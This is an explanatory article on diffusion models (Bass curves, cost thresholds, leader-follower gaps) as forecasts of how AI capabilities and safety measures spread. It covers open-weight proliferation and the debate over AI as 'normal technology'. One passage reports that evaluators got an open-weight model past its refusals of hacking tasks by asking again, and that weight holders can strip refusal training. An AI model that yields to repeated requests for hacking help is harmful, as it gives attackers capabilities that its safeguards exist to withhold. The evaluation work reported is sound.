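# Technology diffusion models as forecasts of how safer and dangerous AI spread

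## What spreads, and three kinds of diffusion model

Technology diffusion is the spread of a technology over time among people, firms or states. A diffusion model describes that spread mathematically, using how far and how fast a technology has already spread to estimate when it will reach everyone else. Sociologists and economists developed such models for products like seed and household appliances. Researchers now apply them to artificial intelligence (AI), partly to forecast its economic effects and partly because they worry that dangerous capabilities may reach people who would misuse them before protective measures reach the people who need them.

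### Origins in rural sociology

The field began with a study of hybrid corn in Iowa. The sociologists Ryan and Gross reported in *Acceptance and diffusion of hybrid corn seed in two Iowa communities* that the seed left the experimental stage in about 1927, and that practically every farmer in the state used it little more than ten years later. Some farmers planted it ten years before others. The state's Agricultural Experiment Station paid for the study in the hope of speeding up later farm innovations, and Gross interviewed 300 farmers in the communities of Scranton and Grand Junction, according to Iowa State University's *Changing How We Understand Change*. Most of the farmers first heard of the seed from salesmen, but mainly neighbours persuaded them to try it. The number of new adopters per year followed a bell shape, so the running total followed an S-shaped curve, rising slowly at first,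 then steeply, then levelling off.

*The Origins and Development of the Diffusion of Innovations Paradigm* (Valente and Rogers, 1995) describes how this style of research spread, first through a loose circle of rural sociologists in the American Midwest. Everett Rogers had studied at Iowa State under one of them, George Beal. *Diffusion of Innovations* (Rogers, 2003; first published in 1962) brought together findings from several hundred studies and sorted adopters into groups, from "innovators" and "early adopters" to "laggards".

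Farmers who planted hybrid corn profited from it themselves, but many AI safety measures mostly benefit people other than the developer who pays for them. This is one reason to be careful about applying results from older diffusion studies to AI.

### Terms

In an essay on AI as a "normal technology" for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor distinguish four things that "AI is spreading" can mean. Invention means developing new methods, such as the large language model, which learns from huge amounts of text to predict and produce language. Innovation means developing products from those methods, such as a chatbot. Adoption is a person's or firm's decision to use a product, as when a hospital installs a tool that predicts sepsis. Diffusion is the wider social process through which adoption rises. By August 2024, for instance, 40% of US adults used generative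 AI, within two years of the first mass-market product.

Proliferation, a term from arms control, means the spread of a dangerous capability to actors who did not have it. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a July 2026 analysis by the British government's AI Security Institute, gives a recent example. The institute tested GLM-5.2, a model that anyone can download, on 70 short hacking tasks, and the model did about as well as the best company-controlled models of four months earlier. People could previously get this skill only through a service with monitoring and safeguards, but now they could get it on private machines without either.

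### Four things that can spread

The use of AI products is the most familiar of the things that spread. Consumers and firms decide whether to adopt a product by weighing its usefulness against its price and the trouble of changing how they work.

The ability to build or run a dangerous model spreads by other routes. Building one takes computing power, data and skilled people, while running an existing one takes far less. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) lists the ways an actor can get a capability that its developer has withheld: develop it independently, steal the model, train a copy on the original's answers (distillation), buy access through an intermediary, or wait for a competitor or foreign developer to release something comparable. State agencies and organised criminals can try all of these, but a small hospital's security team usually cannot.

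Safety measures inside models include training a model to refuse harmful requests, filtering its inputs and outputs, and monitoring users. The adopter of these measures is the developer. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) reports that safety practices vary widely between developers and between jurisdictions, and that there is no common standard for deciding when an advanced model is fit for open release.

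The remaining category is defences in the outside world, such as patched software, checks on orders for synthetic DNA, and stockpiles of protective equipment. Many of these involve no AI. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) distinguishes this kind of adaptation from interventions that modify what AI systems can do, and calls for more attention to adaptation. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) makes societal resilience a separate research area, alongside risk assessment, safety in development, and control after deployment.

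The incentives behind safer AI and dangerous AI differ too much to treat their spread as a single race. Whoever acquires a capability gets the use of it, but a developer that makes its system safer often bears an alignment tax, the extra cost or lost performance it accepts for safety, while much of the benefit goes to other people. Commey writes a private laboratory's objective as π − χJ, where π is profit, J is the total harm its release causes (with later harm discounted) and χ is the share of that harm the laboratory itself bears. If χ is close to zero, the laboratory has almost no reason to give up profit for safety, however much harm a safety measure would prevent. Liability and regulation can raise χ, and reputation may also raise it somewhat.

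Security also requires wider adoption than commercial success does. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, points out that an attacker on critical infrastructure needs only one overlooked vulnerability, whereas defenders have to find and patch all of them. A product is a great commercial success if nine firms in ten adopt it, but a security fix installed by nine hospitals in ten still leaves a tenth of them open to attack, and one capable terrorist group may be enough to cause a catastrophe.

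Dangerous capabilities also spread because they become cheaper to acquire over time, whereas nothing comparable leads a hospital to patch its computers. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Toner distinguishes policies aimed at the frontier, the highest level of capability any developer has reached, from policies aimed at a fixed level of capability, such as the ability to help a novice hack a power grid. The cost of reaching the frontier keeps rising, so few can follow, but the cost of reaching a fixed level falls quickly once someone has reached it. Toner compares this to a world in which a nuclear weapon took less uranium every year. Inspectors could begin by watching a few enrichment plants, but would eventually have to watch anyone with a large plot of land.

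### Open and closed models, and the time to prepare

How a developer releases a model affects how much control it keeps. Users can reach a closed model only through an interface that the developer controls, so the developer can watch for misuse, ban users, repair safeguards when someone finds a hole in them and, if necessary, withdraw the model. Anyone can download, run and modify the trained parameters, or weights, of an open-weight model, so its developer permanently loses these options on release, as AISI notes. Downloaded copies keep the model's training to refuse harmful requests, but people who hold the weights can often undo that training easily. Sometimes they don't need to. When the open-weight model DeepSeek V4-Pro refused some of AISI's hacking tasks, the testers got past the refusals by asking again a few times.

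Open weights also help defenders. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) observes that defenders can inspect and adapt such models and run them on their own infrastructure to look for vulnerabilities or respond to attacks, without depending on a handful of companies. A single release can therefore spread both dangerous and defensive capabilities.

The preparation window is the time between a capability's first appearance in a restricted model and its availability without safeguards. Toner calls much the same thing an "adaptation buffer". The window's length depends on the lag between closed and open-weight models, which the Singapore Consensus puts at 3 to 12 months depending on the capability. Toner suggests that developers can lengthen the buffer by delaying open releases, and researchers can lengthen it by forecasting a dangerous capability before it arrives, so that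 preparation starts early. Toner's buffer can therefore be longer than the preparation window, because it starts at a clear forecast, before any model has the capability.

A window helps only if defenders use it in time, and having a model is not the same as having protection in place. Commey makes the condition exact. Suppose a developer gives selected defenders a model early and plans to release it publicly at time τ. The defenders gain a head start only if

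T_P < min(T_S, τ),

where T_P is the time they take to deploy working protection and T_S is the time sophisticated adversaries take to obtain a substitute. Commey treats both times as random, with a constant chance of success from one moment to the next, and assumes as a baseline that adversaries need 1.05 years on average. If the defenders need one year on average (a number chosen here for illustration) and public release comes after six months, the chance that they finish first is about 32%. Cancelling the public release altogether raises it only to 51%, because the adversaries have other routes. None of these inputs is a measurement, but the arithmetic explains why the speed of deployment can matter as much as the length of the window.

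### The offence-defence balance

Timing determines who has a capability and when. Once both sides have it, the outcome depends on the offence-defence balance, meaning whether the technology helps attackers or defenders more. The idea comes from the study of war. Glaser and Kaufmann, in *What Is the Offense-Defense Balance and How Can We Measure It?*, define it as the ratio of the cost of the forces an attacker needs to take territory to the cost of the forces the defender has deployed. Uses outside land warfare are looser. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) finds that the phrase has been used to refer to the extent of damage, to vulnerability and to the difficulty of an attack. It suggests that asking which way AI shifts the balance is more useful than asking who is ahead. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns that such shifts can be hard to predict,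 since a tool that finds software flaws can help people fix them or exploit them.

The balance between attack and defence may also shift as a technology spreads. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?*, built simple models of ground invasions and of cyberattacks that exploit undiscovered software flaws. In both, increases in investment by the two sides help the attacker when investment is low and the defender once it is high enough. If AI behaves similarly, a capability would be more dangerous early in its spread than later. This is an argument by analogy, and biology may well be an exception. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, give the example of a very capable protein model that still cannot easily find a cure for a toxic agent designed with a weaker model.

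*Superintelligence Strategy* recommends spreading dual-use technology widely where it favours defence, and withholding it where it favours offence and could cause a catastrophe. Toner accepts the danger but doubts that anyone can withhold a given capability indefinitely. Toner would focus instead on using the delay before it spreads well, while conceding that the delay might be too short. The disagreement is largely about how fast capabilities spread, a question diffusion models should be able to help answer.

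### Three kinds of model

An adoption curve gives the number of users over time. In the simplest version, the number of new adopters each month is proportional to the number of existing users multiplied by the share of people who have yet to adopt. Growth is slow at first because there are few users to imitate, and slow at the end because few people are left to adopt. The best-known refinement, which Frank Bass published in 1969, adds a term for outside influences such as advertising. The forecaster also needs a ceiling, the number of people who will ever adopt, which is hard to estimate from early data. Adoption curves suit products with many independent buyers better than they suit bioweapons, where the first malicious user matters more than the total number of users.

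A cost-threshold model gives the number of actors who can afford a capability. In the version by Pilz and colleagues, a capability appears once an AI model passes a certain level of performance. The price of reaching that level falls as chips improve and better algorithms need fewer calculations, and each actor gains access when the price falls within its budget. Suppose a capability costs $100 million to build today and the price halves every year. A company with $10 million can afford it after about 3.3 years, and a hobbyist with $10,000 can afford it after about 13.3. The hobbyist waits only four times as long with a thousandth of the company's budget. The same improvements let the richest developers build more capable models, so access widens while the leaders stay ahead. If someone publishes the weights, the hobbyist no longer needs a training budget.

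A leader-follower model tracks the gap between developers, or between countries. In *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026), the follower advances through its own research and by absorbing a fixed fraction of the leader's advantage each month. It gains less from absorption as the gap narrows. If the leader stopped, absorption alone, at Gan's rate of about 10.6% a month, would halve the gap about every six and a half months but never quite close it. The follower would have to cover the last stretch through its own research. A leader-follower model can show what a pause by the leader would do, which an adoption curve cannot, but it does not represent the users of AI, such as hospitals, hackers and households.

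Formal work of any of these kinds is still scarce. Roman and Bertolotti write in *Toward a new AI winter?* (2026) that the literature on the dynamics of AI diffusion "remains surprisingly underdeveloped", with many conceptual frameworks and few quantitative models. Their examples are four studies, which cover AI patents in the United States, staff and students at an American university, more than 380,000 firms in Germany, Austria and Switzerland, and a single financial company. All four concern the development or use of AI in the ordinary economy. Models of how dangerous capabilities spread are newer and rest on less data. Pilz and colleagues describe their curves as conceptual and make no empirical claim about the slopes. Gan takes the main inputs from a published scenario, and Commey keeps the evidence from actual releases separate from the model's calibration.

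## The Bass adoption curve and its record on early data

The Bass model turns the S-shape that Ryan and Gross found among Iowa's corn farmers into an equation with three parameters. Bass developed it to forecast sales of durable goods such as colour televisions. *Forecasting distributed energy resources adoption for power systems* lists telecom equipment, semiconductor chips and medical products among its many later applications. The model is attractive for forecasting AI because it needs only a count of adopters over time, but such counts contain little information about the final number of adopters until the curve has begun to bend.

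### The equation

The market size, m, is the number of people or organisations that will ever adopt. F(t) is the share of them that have adopted by time t. The number of adopters is then mF(t), and the share yet to adopt is 1 − F(t).

Bass assumed that two influences lead the remaining people to adopt. The coefficient of innovation, p, is the rate at which they adopt regardless of what others have done, perhaps because of an advertisement or a pressing need. ("Innovation" here does not mean developing a product.) The coefficient of imitation, q, measures the influence of existing adopters, and its effect increases as F grows. *Too Human to Model* (Zeng, Brown and Rounsevell, 2025) restates this as a rule for a single person, who each year adopts with probability p because of outside influence, or with probability q times the share of their neighbours who have already adopted.

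For someone who has not yet adopted, the rate of adoption is therefore p + qF. Multiplying by the share of such people gives the growth of F:

dF/dt = (1 − F)(p + qF).

To solve this, put everything involving F on one side and integrate, starting from F = 0 at launch:

ln[(p + qF) / (p(1 − F))] = (p + q)t.

Rearranging for F gives the S-curve:

F(t) = [1 − e^(−(p+q)t)] / [1 + (q/p)e^(−(p+q)t)].

The number of new adopters per year is m times dF/dt. Multiplied out, dF/dt equals p + (q − p)F − qF², a parabola whose highest point is at F = (q − p)/2q. At that point the fraction inside the logarithm comes to exactly q/p, so the time of peak adoption is

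ln(q/p) / (p + q).

This peak always comes slightly before half the market has adopted. If p is larger than q, there is no peak, and the number of new adopters falls from the day of launch.

### A faster and a slower curve

Across many past products, p has averaged about 0.03 a year and q about 0.38. If an AI tool spread at those rates, new adoption would peak after 6.2 years, and half the market would have the tool after about 6.5.

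Suppose a safety measure has the same q but a p of only 0.01. Organisations copy each other just as readily, but fewer of them adopt the measure unprompted, because much of its benefit goes to other people. It takes about 9.5 years to reach half of its market. These numbers are invented, but they show how much a small difference in p can delay adoption.

| Years since launch | AI tool (p = 0.03) | Safety measure (p = 0.01) |
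|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4% | 1% |
| 5 | 33% | 13% |
| 10 | 81% | 55% |
| 15 | 97% | 90% |

When the tool has reached half its market, the safety measure has reached 23% of its market. Almost all of the delay of about three years builds up at the start, when there are few adopters to copy. After that, the two curves have nearly the same shape.

All these percentages are shares of m, not of everyone who ought to adopt. If only 60% of hospitals would ever install a defence voluntarily, "half the market" is 30% of hospitals, and adoption cannot reach 90% of hospitals however large p and q are.

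### Subsidies and mandates

Bass's original equation has no price in it. In a survey of Bass-type models, Langrené, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The dynamics of innovation diffusion*, describe an extension from 1994 that multiplies the right-hand side by a factor x(t):

dF/dt = (1 − F)(p + qF) × x(t).

The factor x depends on the percentage change in price and on other variables. When x is 1, the extension reduces to the original model. If a subsidy raises x to 2 for one year, adoption makes two years' progress in that year and then stays a year ahead, so the safety measure reaches half its market after 8.5 years instead of 9.5. Since x responds to changes in price and not to its level, a single price cut speeds up adoption only temporarily. Keeping x at 1.5 would bring the halfway point forward to 6.3 years, but the price would have to keep falling throughout.

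A simple way to represent a mandate is to add a term h to the rate p + qF, where h is the rate at which enforcement brings in organisations that would otherwise have waited. Suppose a regulator makes the safety measure compulsory after five years, when 13% have it, and h is 0.5 a year. Adoption then passes half within another year and reaches 90% at about 7.9 years, instead of 15 without the mandate. A mandate can also raise m, which is the only way to reach organisations that would never have adopted by choice.

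Forecasts usually leave out policy changes. Kharrazi, Gonzalez and colleagues (2018) used a version of the Bass model and assumed no new incentives in *Forecasting the Maturation of Electronic Health Record Functions Among US Hospitals*. They warn that new policies could change the rate of adoption, especially if incentive money went to hospitals that would otherwise lag. They recommend updating the forecast regularly.

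People also plan around subsidies, which neither x nor h captures. *Accelerating the Adoption of Residential Solar Power Systems* (Souyris, Duan and colleagues, 2026) models households in Austin, Texas, that choose between installing solar panels now and waiting. In the simulations, installations speed up before an announced cut in the rebate and drop afterwards, leaving a kink in the curve. A rebate with no end date led to fewer installations than any rebate with one, although it kept the price lowest for longest. Households that expected the rebate to last put off installing, so their neighbours saw fewer panels and put it off too. The simulations cover only one product in one city, but a government that wants hospitals or developers to adopt a safety measure quickly has reason to consider the subsidy's end date as well as its size.

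### Why early data do not settle the curve

Everything so far takes m, p and q as known. A forecaster has to estimate them from the adopters seen to date. If S is the number of adopters so far, the Bass equation for new adopters per year becomes

pm + (q − p)S − (q/m)S².

Early on, S is a small fraction of m, so the last term is close to zero. The data then determine the product pm and the difference q − p, but they can't distinguish a small market where a large share of people adopt spontaneously from a large market where a small share do.

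Suppose one product has a market of 1 million, p = 0.01 and q = 0.38, and another has a market of 4 million, p = 0.0025 and q = 0.3725. Both have the same pm and q − p. After three years, the first has about 53,900 adopters and the second about 54,700, a difference of 1.5%, which many surveys could not detect. After ten years, the totals are about 554,000 and 867,000, and eventually the second product has four times as many users.

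Estimates made in this situation tend to put m and p too low and q too high. Van Den Bulte and Lilien (1997), in *Bias and systematic change in the parameter estimates of macro-level diffusion models*, note that the estimated ceiling, m, is often close to the number of people who have already adopted. They tracked the estimates for twelve innovations as new data came in. On average, each 10% rise in the observed number of adopters came with a rise of about 5% in the estimated m, a rise of 15% in p and a fall of 10% in q. Their simulations produced drifts of about the same size even when the Bass model was exactly right, so the drift does not show that the model is wrong. They found that in realistic conditions the usual estimation method can put m and p 20% too low and q 30% too high.

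Errors of that size can be hard to notice. Applied to the faster curve above, they move the peak only from 6.2 years to 5.8 and barely change the number of new adopters at the peak, but the forecast misses a fifth of the eventual market. A more flexible model does not necessarily help. When Van Den Bulte and Lilien added parameters for six of the innovations, the estimates drifted more. *The Impact of Heterogeneity and Ill-Conditioning on Diffusion Model Parameter Estimates* reports that estimates drift in opposite directions depending on whether the adoption curve leans early or late.

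*The Limits to Learning a Diffusion Model* (Baek, Farias and colleagues, 2020) proves a limit on how much a better statistical method can help. If the true market size is N and the forecaster has seen k adoptions, the expected squared error of any unbiased estimate of N, as a fraction of N², is at least of the order of N²/k³. The forecaster therefore needs to see roughly N^(2/3) adoptions before the estimate is useful.

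In a market of a million, that is 10,000 adopters, or 1%. Baek and colleagues show that when people adopt almost entirely by imitation, the forecaster has to wait until at least two-thirds of the time to the peak has passed. The wait is this long because the number of adopters grows nearly exponentially at first, and going from one adopter to 10,000 takes four tenfold increases, while reaching a million would take six. The wait is shorter when many people adopt spontaneously. Counts of AI users are messier than the proof assumes. It assumes that the forecaster already knows q and pm, that the Bass equation is exactly true, and that the only noise is the random timing of individual adoptions.

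Baek and colleagues checked the result on Amazon products, using reviews as a stand-in for purchases, and found that actual errors behaved much as the theory predicted. They also tested it on American data on flu-like illness, because a close relative of the Bass model describes epidemics. Two-thirds of the way to the peak, about half of their forecasts of its height were still off by more than 50%, but almost 90% came within 50% when they supplied the true population size. Population size is harder to estimate from early data than the speed of imitation, which is fairly easy to learn.

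Outside information about the ceiling therefore helps a great deal. For COVID-19, Baek and colleagues estimated the ceiling in regions where infections had already peaked, then used those estimates for similar regions where they had not yet peaked. A forecaster of defensive measures can often just count the hospitals or water companies that need protection, although how many will ever act is still uncertain. For general AI use, nobody knows how many tasks people will eventually hand over.

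Even the growth rate is uncertain for AI, partly because researchers measure different things. *Agentic AI and Occupational Displacement* (2026) compares several sources for the growth rate of a logistic curve, which is the Bass curve without spontaneous adopters. McKinsey's yearly surveys of companies, with nine data points, give 0.25. The share of American job advertisements on Indeed that mention AI gives 0.13. Gartner, a consultancy, forecasts that the share of business applications containing AI agents will rise from under 5% to 40% in a year, which implies a rate of about 2.1. The paper uses 0.85 for its leading group of regions. If these are yearly rates, going from 10% to 90% of the market takes about 34 years at the lowest rate and two at the highest. This range overstates the disagreement about any single measure, because it mixes broad AI use with one kind of product, and surveys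 with a forecast. But anyone fitting an adoption curve for AI first has to choose among these measures.

### A test on solar panels

Souyris and colleagues also tested how well the Bass model forecasts from the early part of a curve. They fitted it to 33 quarters of solar installations in Austin, from the start of 2004 to early 2012, and used it to predict the next five. On average it missed by 47%, or 106 households a quarter. Their own model missed by 16%, or 32 households.

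The authors blame the timing, because adoption was still early and had not yet taken on the S-shape that the equation fits. The fitted values support this explanation. With p = 0.0005 and q = 0.046 a quarter, the formula above puts the peak about 24 years after the data begin, and the data covered a little over eight years.

The better model used much more information. For each household, it estimated the cost of panels after the rebate and the savings on electricity, and it counted the neighbours within a mile who already had panels. It also assumed that households could look ahead and delay buying. A version with the same data in which households did not look ahead missed by 43%, hardly better than Bass. Versions that left out the neighbours missed by 30% to 38%. So people did imitate others, as Bass assumed, but the imitation was local, and people's expectations also mattered.

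The gap between the Bass model's 47% error and the new model's 16% probably somewhat overstates the new model's advantage. The new model was chosen as the best of 30 variants based on errors in the same five test quarters, so its result may be partly luck. Its lead over the Bass model does not depend on that choice, since every variant that used the number of neighbours directly had an error between 14% and 26%. But replacing that number with its logarithm, a seemingly minor change, raised the error to 55%, worse than the Bass model's.

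This test covered one product in one city for only five quarters, but it suggests that a Bass curve fitted to the first few years of an AI product or safety measure could be badly wrong even about the following year. A forecaster would do better with data on who is adopting, what it costs them and whom they copy, but such data are rarely available at the start.

### Generations, competitors and people who stop

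The basic Bass model assumes that there is one product, that the number of eventual adopters is fixed, and that people adopt the product once and never give it up. AI doesn't fit any of these assumptions very well, but researchers have relaxed each of them in later versions of the model.

*The AI Transformation Gap Index (AITG)* (2026) argues that a single curve sets the ceiling too low, because each wave of a technology makes new uses possible. It uses three overlapping curves for AI: one for older machine learning and automation, one for generative AI and agents, and one for more autonomous systems. This is more realistic, but the forecaster must supply a ceiling and a speed for a wave that has barely begun, and early data were not enough to determine the ceiling even for a single curve.

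An older approach, which Norton and Bass published in 1987, links the generations. Langrené and colleagues give the formulas. With two generations, sales are

first generation: F₁b₁(1 − F₂)

second generation: F₂(b₂ + F₁b₁),

where F₁ and F₂ are the two adoption curves, and b₁ and b₂ are the potential sales that each generation adds, including repeat purchases. Suppose b₁ is 100, b₂ is 50, the first generation has reached 60% and the second 30%. The first then sells 42 units a year and the second 33, of which 18 come from customers who would otherwise have bought the first. Total use keeps growing while the older product declines.

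Such replacement could cause problems for safety. If a defence works only against one generation of AI, adoption has to start again with the next. At the slower rates in the example above, each defence would take 9.5 years to reach half its market, far longer than a generation of AI models lasts.

Competition can be added in a similar way. Langrené and colleagues describe a 2008 model of game consoles in which two firms, such as Sony and Microsoft, each release successive generations, and the market open to one depends on what the other does. The same structure could represent a safer AI product competing with a cheaper, riskier one. The safer product's sales ceiling would then depend partly on its rival, so a forecast based only on its own past sales would miss that influence.

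People can also stop using a technology. One model in the survey subtracts a term μS from the growth in adopters, where μ is the rate at which existing users drop out. Suppose that 10% of the organisations using the safety measure let it lapse each year, perhaps by failing to renew a contract or install updates. With p = 0.01 and q = 0.38, adoption then levels off at about 75% instead of approaching 100%, because at that level new adopters only replace those who leave. A defence that needs nearly everyone to take part would fail at that level, even if its early growth had looked promising.

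Agent-based models simulate each person or firm separately, so they can show effects that an aggregate curve hides by using only average values of p and q. Langrené and colleagues report that diffusion usually slows when people differ in either p or q alone, but can speed up when they differ in both. Adoption peaks later in networks where well-connected people mostly know each other, and it can stall altogether if some people react against what certain others do.

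### Booms and busts

In all but the last few of these models, adoption rises smoothly to its ceiling. In their February 2026 paper on the possibility of a new AI winter (a collapse in funding and interest like that of the 1980s), Roman and Bertolotti examine what happens when the ceiling moves and investors chase demand.

Roman and Bertolotti model ten related technologies, each linked to about five others. Demand y for each technology grows along an S-curve towards a ceiling u. The ceiling never falls, and it rises when the linked technologies are more developed than the technology itself. Better chips, for instance, make more uses of language models possible. A parameter σ sets how fast the ceiling rises. Roman and Bertolotti call σ the diffusion rate, but it describes progress spreading between technologies rather than a product spreading between users.

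With only this mechanism, growth is steady but can pause. A technology may level off, then start growing again when related technologies catch up and overtake it. A high growth rate combined with a low σ leads to earlier stagnation at a lower level, because each technology reaches its ceiling before related technologies have raised it.

The full model adds supply, x, and investment, z. Investment creates supply, supply satisfies demand and so uses it up for a while, and successful sales attract more investment. The equation for demand becomes

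dy/dt = ry(1 − y/u) − αxy,

where r is the rate at which demand recovers and α is the strength of the response when supply meets demand. For simplicity, the authors use the same α for how fast sales satisfy demand and how fast they attract investment.

For a single product with a fixed ceiling, demand settles at a steady level if investors respond weakly. If the strength of their response, α, exceeds a critical value, about 0.005 with the paper's parameters, they overshoot. Supply outruns demand, sales fall, investment dries up, demand recovers, and the cycle repeats. The critical value is inversely proportional to the ceiling, so with a ceiling five times as high, an α of 0.001 is enough to start the cycle. This helps explain the result for the whole network when α is 0.001. Demand settles if σ is also 0.001, but if σ is 0.005, the ceilings keep rising and demand goes through irregular booms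 and busts.

These swings are chaotic, meaning that two runs with almost identical starting points soon diverge. The booms and busts generally grow larger until demand collapses to zero. If a few technologies have most of the links, the instability starts at lower values of α and σ.

If this model is right, rapid early growth may be an overshoot, and a slowdown may be a pause before another boom or the beginning of a collapse. In the unstable case, demand crashes even while the ceiling keeps growing, so a high ceiling does not prevent a collapse. In the Bass model, by contrast, rapid growth means that the market is heading for its ceiling, a slowdown means that it is getting close, and the total number of adopters never falls.

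There is not much evidence yet that AI behaves this way. Roman and Bertolotti chose their parameters to illustrate typical behaviour, not to match real markets, and they did not fit the model to AI adoption. They mainly compare its booms and busts with 6.1 million sales of non-fungible tokens (digital collectibles) between 2017 and 2021, based on a visual resemblance. Their advice also conflicts somewhat with their results. They recommend slower investment and more diffusion between technologies, but in the full model a higher σ is one cause of the instability. They respond that open standards can help by spreading links more evenly instead of concentrating them in a few hubs.

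If a bust came, companies might cancel AI projects and developers short of money might cut their spending on safety, but people who had already downloaded the weights of a dangerous model would still have them.

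## The argument that AI will spread slowly through workplaces

Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to take decades to transform the economy, however fast its capabilities improve. Their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, "AI as Normal Technology", compares AI with electricity and the internet, which changed a great deal, but gradually. They offer this as the median outcome, attach no probabilities to it and leave out military AI. If they are right, hospitals, regulators and power companies have much longer to prepare than one might assume from the pace of new model releases.

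### The argument, step by step

The argument starts by separating invention, innovation, adoption and diffusion. A better model changes little until someone builds a product from it, people decide to use the product and firms reorganise their work around it. Each step has its own limit on how fast it can happen. Test results show progress only in invention. GPT-4 reportedly scored among the top 10% on the American bar exam, but the exam mostly rewards knowledge of the law, and practising law takes skills that are much harder to test.

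Turning a model into a reliable product often requires experience in the real world. AlphaZero, a game-playing program, surpassed people at chess within hours by playing against itself. Self-driving cars improved through a similar process of practice and correction, but this took more than two decades because safety concerns limited how many cars a company could put on the road at each stage. Firms leave much of what they know unwritten, so developers may have to repeat this process in each industry, and sometimes in each firm.

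Adoption is slowest where mistakes can do serious harm. Narayanan and Kapoor had earlier listed about 50 uses of machine learning to make decisions about individuals, such as predicting crime or child maltreatment. Most relied on decades-old statistical techniques. A sepsis tool from the medical-records company Epic shows why buyers are cautious. It did well in internal tests, then missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals and gave doctors many false alarms. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so in testing the tool was partly "predicting" cases that doctors had already spotted. Regulators slow such uses further, and Narayanan and Kapoor want them to. Their forecast is therefore partly a recommendation, and it could prove wrong if governments choose differently.

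In ordinary work, AI can spread only as fast as people and organisations change. The economic historian Paul David found that electric power barely raised measured productivity for nearly 40 years after Edison opened the first central generating station. Factory owners gained little until they redesigned their buildings around the production line and changed how they hired, trained and managed workers. The essay's figures for generative AI follow the same pattern. Although 40% of American adults used it in August 2024, it took up only 0.5% to 3.5% of work hours. Because it was used for so little of the working week, the estimated gain in labour productivity was only 0.125 to 0.875 percentage points, even though that implies a quarter more output in each hour of use.

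In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) argue that AI's benefits and risks arise when people deploy it, not when developers build it, so individuals, firms and governments have many chances to intervene between development and deployment. To improve safety, they would put more effort into making society resilient and worry less about the speed of development.

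### Replies from people who expect faster change

The best-known opposing forecast is *AI 2027*, a scenario in which a laboratory working in relative isolation builds superintelligence (AI far more capable than people). *Lab vs. Life*, a review of the "normal technology" essay, describes several replies that people who expect such an outcome might make.

AI can improve inside a laboratory before anyone else adopts it. A model can practise writing code and get immediate feedback without being used in a hospital or a law firm. If it became superhuman at coding, it might also gain skills that carry over to other work. A few laboratories could then use each model to help build the next while most workplaces were still learning to use an old one. Scott Alexander, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, treats this possible recursive self-improvement as the main point of disagreement.

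Narayanan and Kapoor answer that the main obstacles lie outside the AI system, so a better design cannot remove them. For example, drugs still need trials on people, and economic policies still need trials on an economy. In 2025 they judged that the field was nowhere close to recursive self-improvement, but conceded in a footnote that their thesis is more likely to be wrong if developers achieve it.

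The argument that AI will spread slowly is more convincing about economic growth than about danger. A laboratory can use its own model for research, and a criminal group can use one for hacking, without waiting for other workplaces to adopt AI. Even a correct forecast of slow workplace adoption can therefore be of little use in predicting when a catastrophe first becomes possible.

*Lab vs. Life* also replies that AI may adapt to the job. Factories had to reorganise around electric motors, but a sufficiently flexible AI system could fit into a firm without the firm having to reorganise. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that this would help much, because earlier technologies have already sped up many of the steps that AI can take over. The remaining obstacles are often legal or organisational. Their guide gives the example of air traffic control, which still runs on mid-twentieth-century technology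 despite the obvious drawbacks of not modernising it.

Competition could also speed up adoption. Start-ups, lightly regulated countries or companies that ignore the rules, as Uber ignored taxi laws, might adopt AI early and drive cautious rivals out of business. Narayanan and Kapoor cite self-driving cars as a counterexample. Waymo expanded carefully and leads the industry, while Cruise lost its licence after a more aggressive launch and Uber had to sell its self-driving unit. They think Waymo's safety contributed to its success. But a regulator could revoke Cruise's licence, and many uses of AI don't require one.

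Finally, AI may already be spreading unusually fast. Epoch AI's *After the ChatGPT Moment* fits a trend to how long older technologies took to reach American households. On that trend, a technology launched in 2022 would take about 8 years to reach 10% of households and 10.5 years to reach 30%. Weekly use of ChatGPT reached 10% of the US population in just under two years and 30% about six months later. The comparison somewhat favors ChatGPT because it matches individuals against households and a free website against goods that people had to buy, but the gap is still large.

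Narayanan and Kapoor reply that "deployment is not diffusion". Almost a year after ChatGPT first offered "thinking" models, which reason at length before answering, fewer than 1% of its users used one on any given day. They also dismiss the famous statistic that ChatGPT gained 100 million users in two months. Apparently it took another year to reach 200 million. In the Bass model's terms, the people who joined in those first two months mostly did so spontaneously, out of curiosity, so that early growth is weak evidence of how strongly later users imitate earlier ones.

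Epoch AI also has some evidence on how much each person uses AI. OpenAI's systems processed 50 times as much text in October 2024 as in November 2023, while the number of ChatGPT users only about tripled. Use per person may therefore have grown by up to 20 times, though some of that growth could come from longer answers. In April 2025, only about 5% of users were paying for the better models. The two sides mostly accept each other's numbers but disagree about which numbers measure diffusion.

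### Trying AI, using it daily and changing what gets done

Surveys from 2025 and 2026 allow a better test because they separate people who have tried AI at work from those who rely on it. The polling company Gallup has repeatedly asked American employees the same question. The figures for 2025 and February 2026 come from Kemp's *AI Use at Work Rises* and *Rising AI Adoption Spurs Workforce Changes*, respectively, and the latest come from Gallup's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

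| Survey | A few times a year or more | A few times a week or more | Daily |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second quarter 2025 | 40% | 19% | 8% |
| August 2025 | 45% | 23% | 10% |
| February 2026 | 50% | 28% | 13% |
| August 2026 | 53% | 32% | 16% |

Most people who use AI at work still do not use it every day, as Narayanan and Kapoor would expect. But a growing proportion of them do, since daily use grew by 60% in the year to August 2026 while the share of people who use AI at all grew by only 18%.

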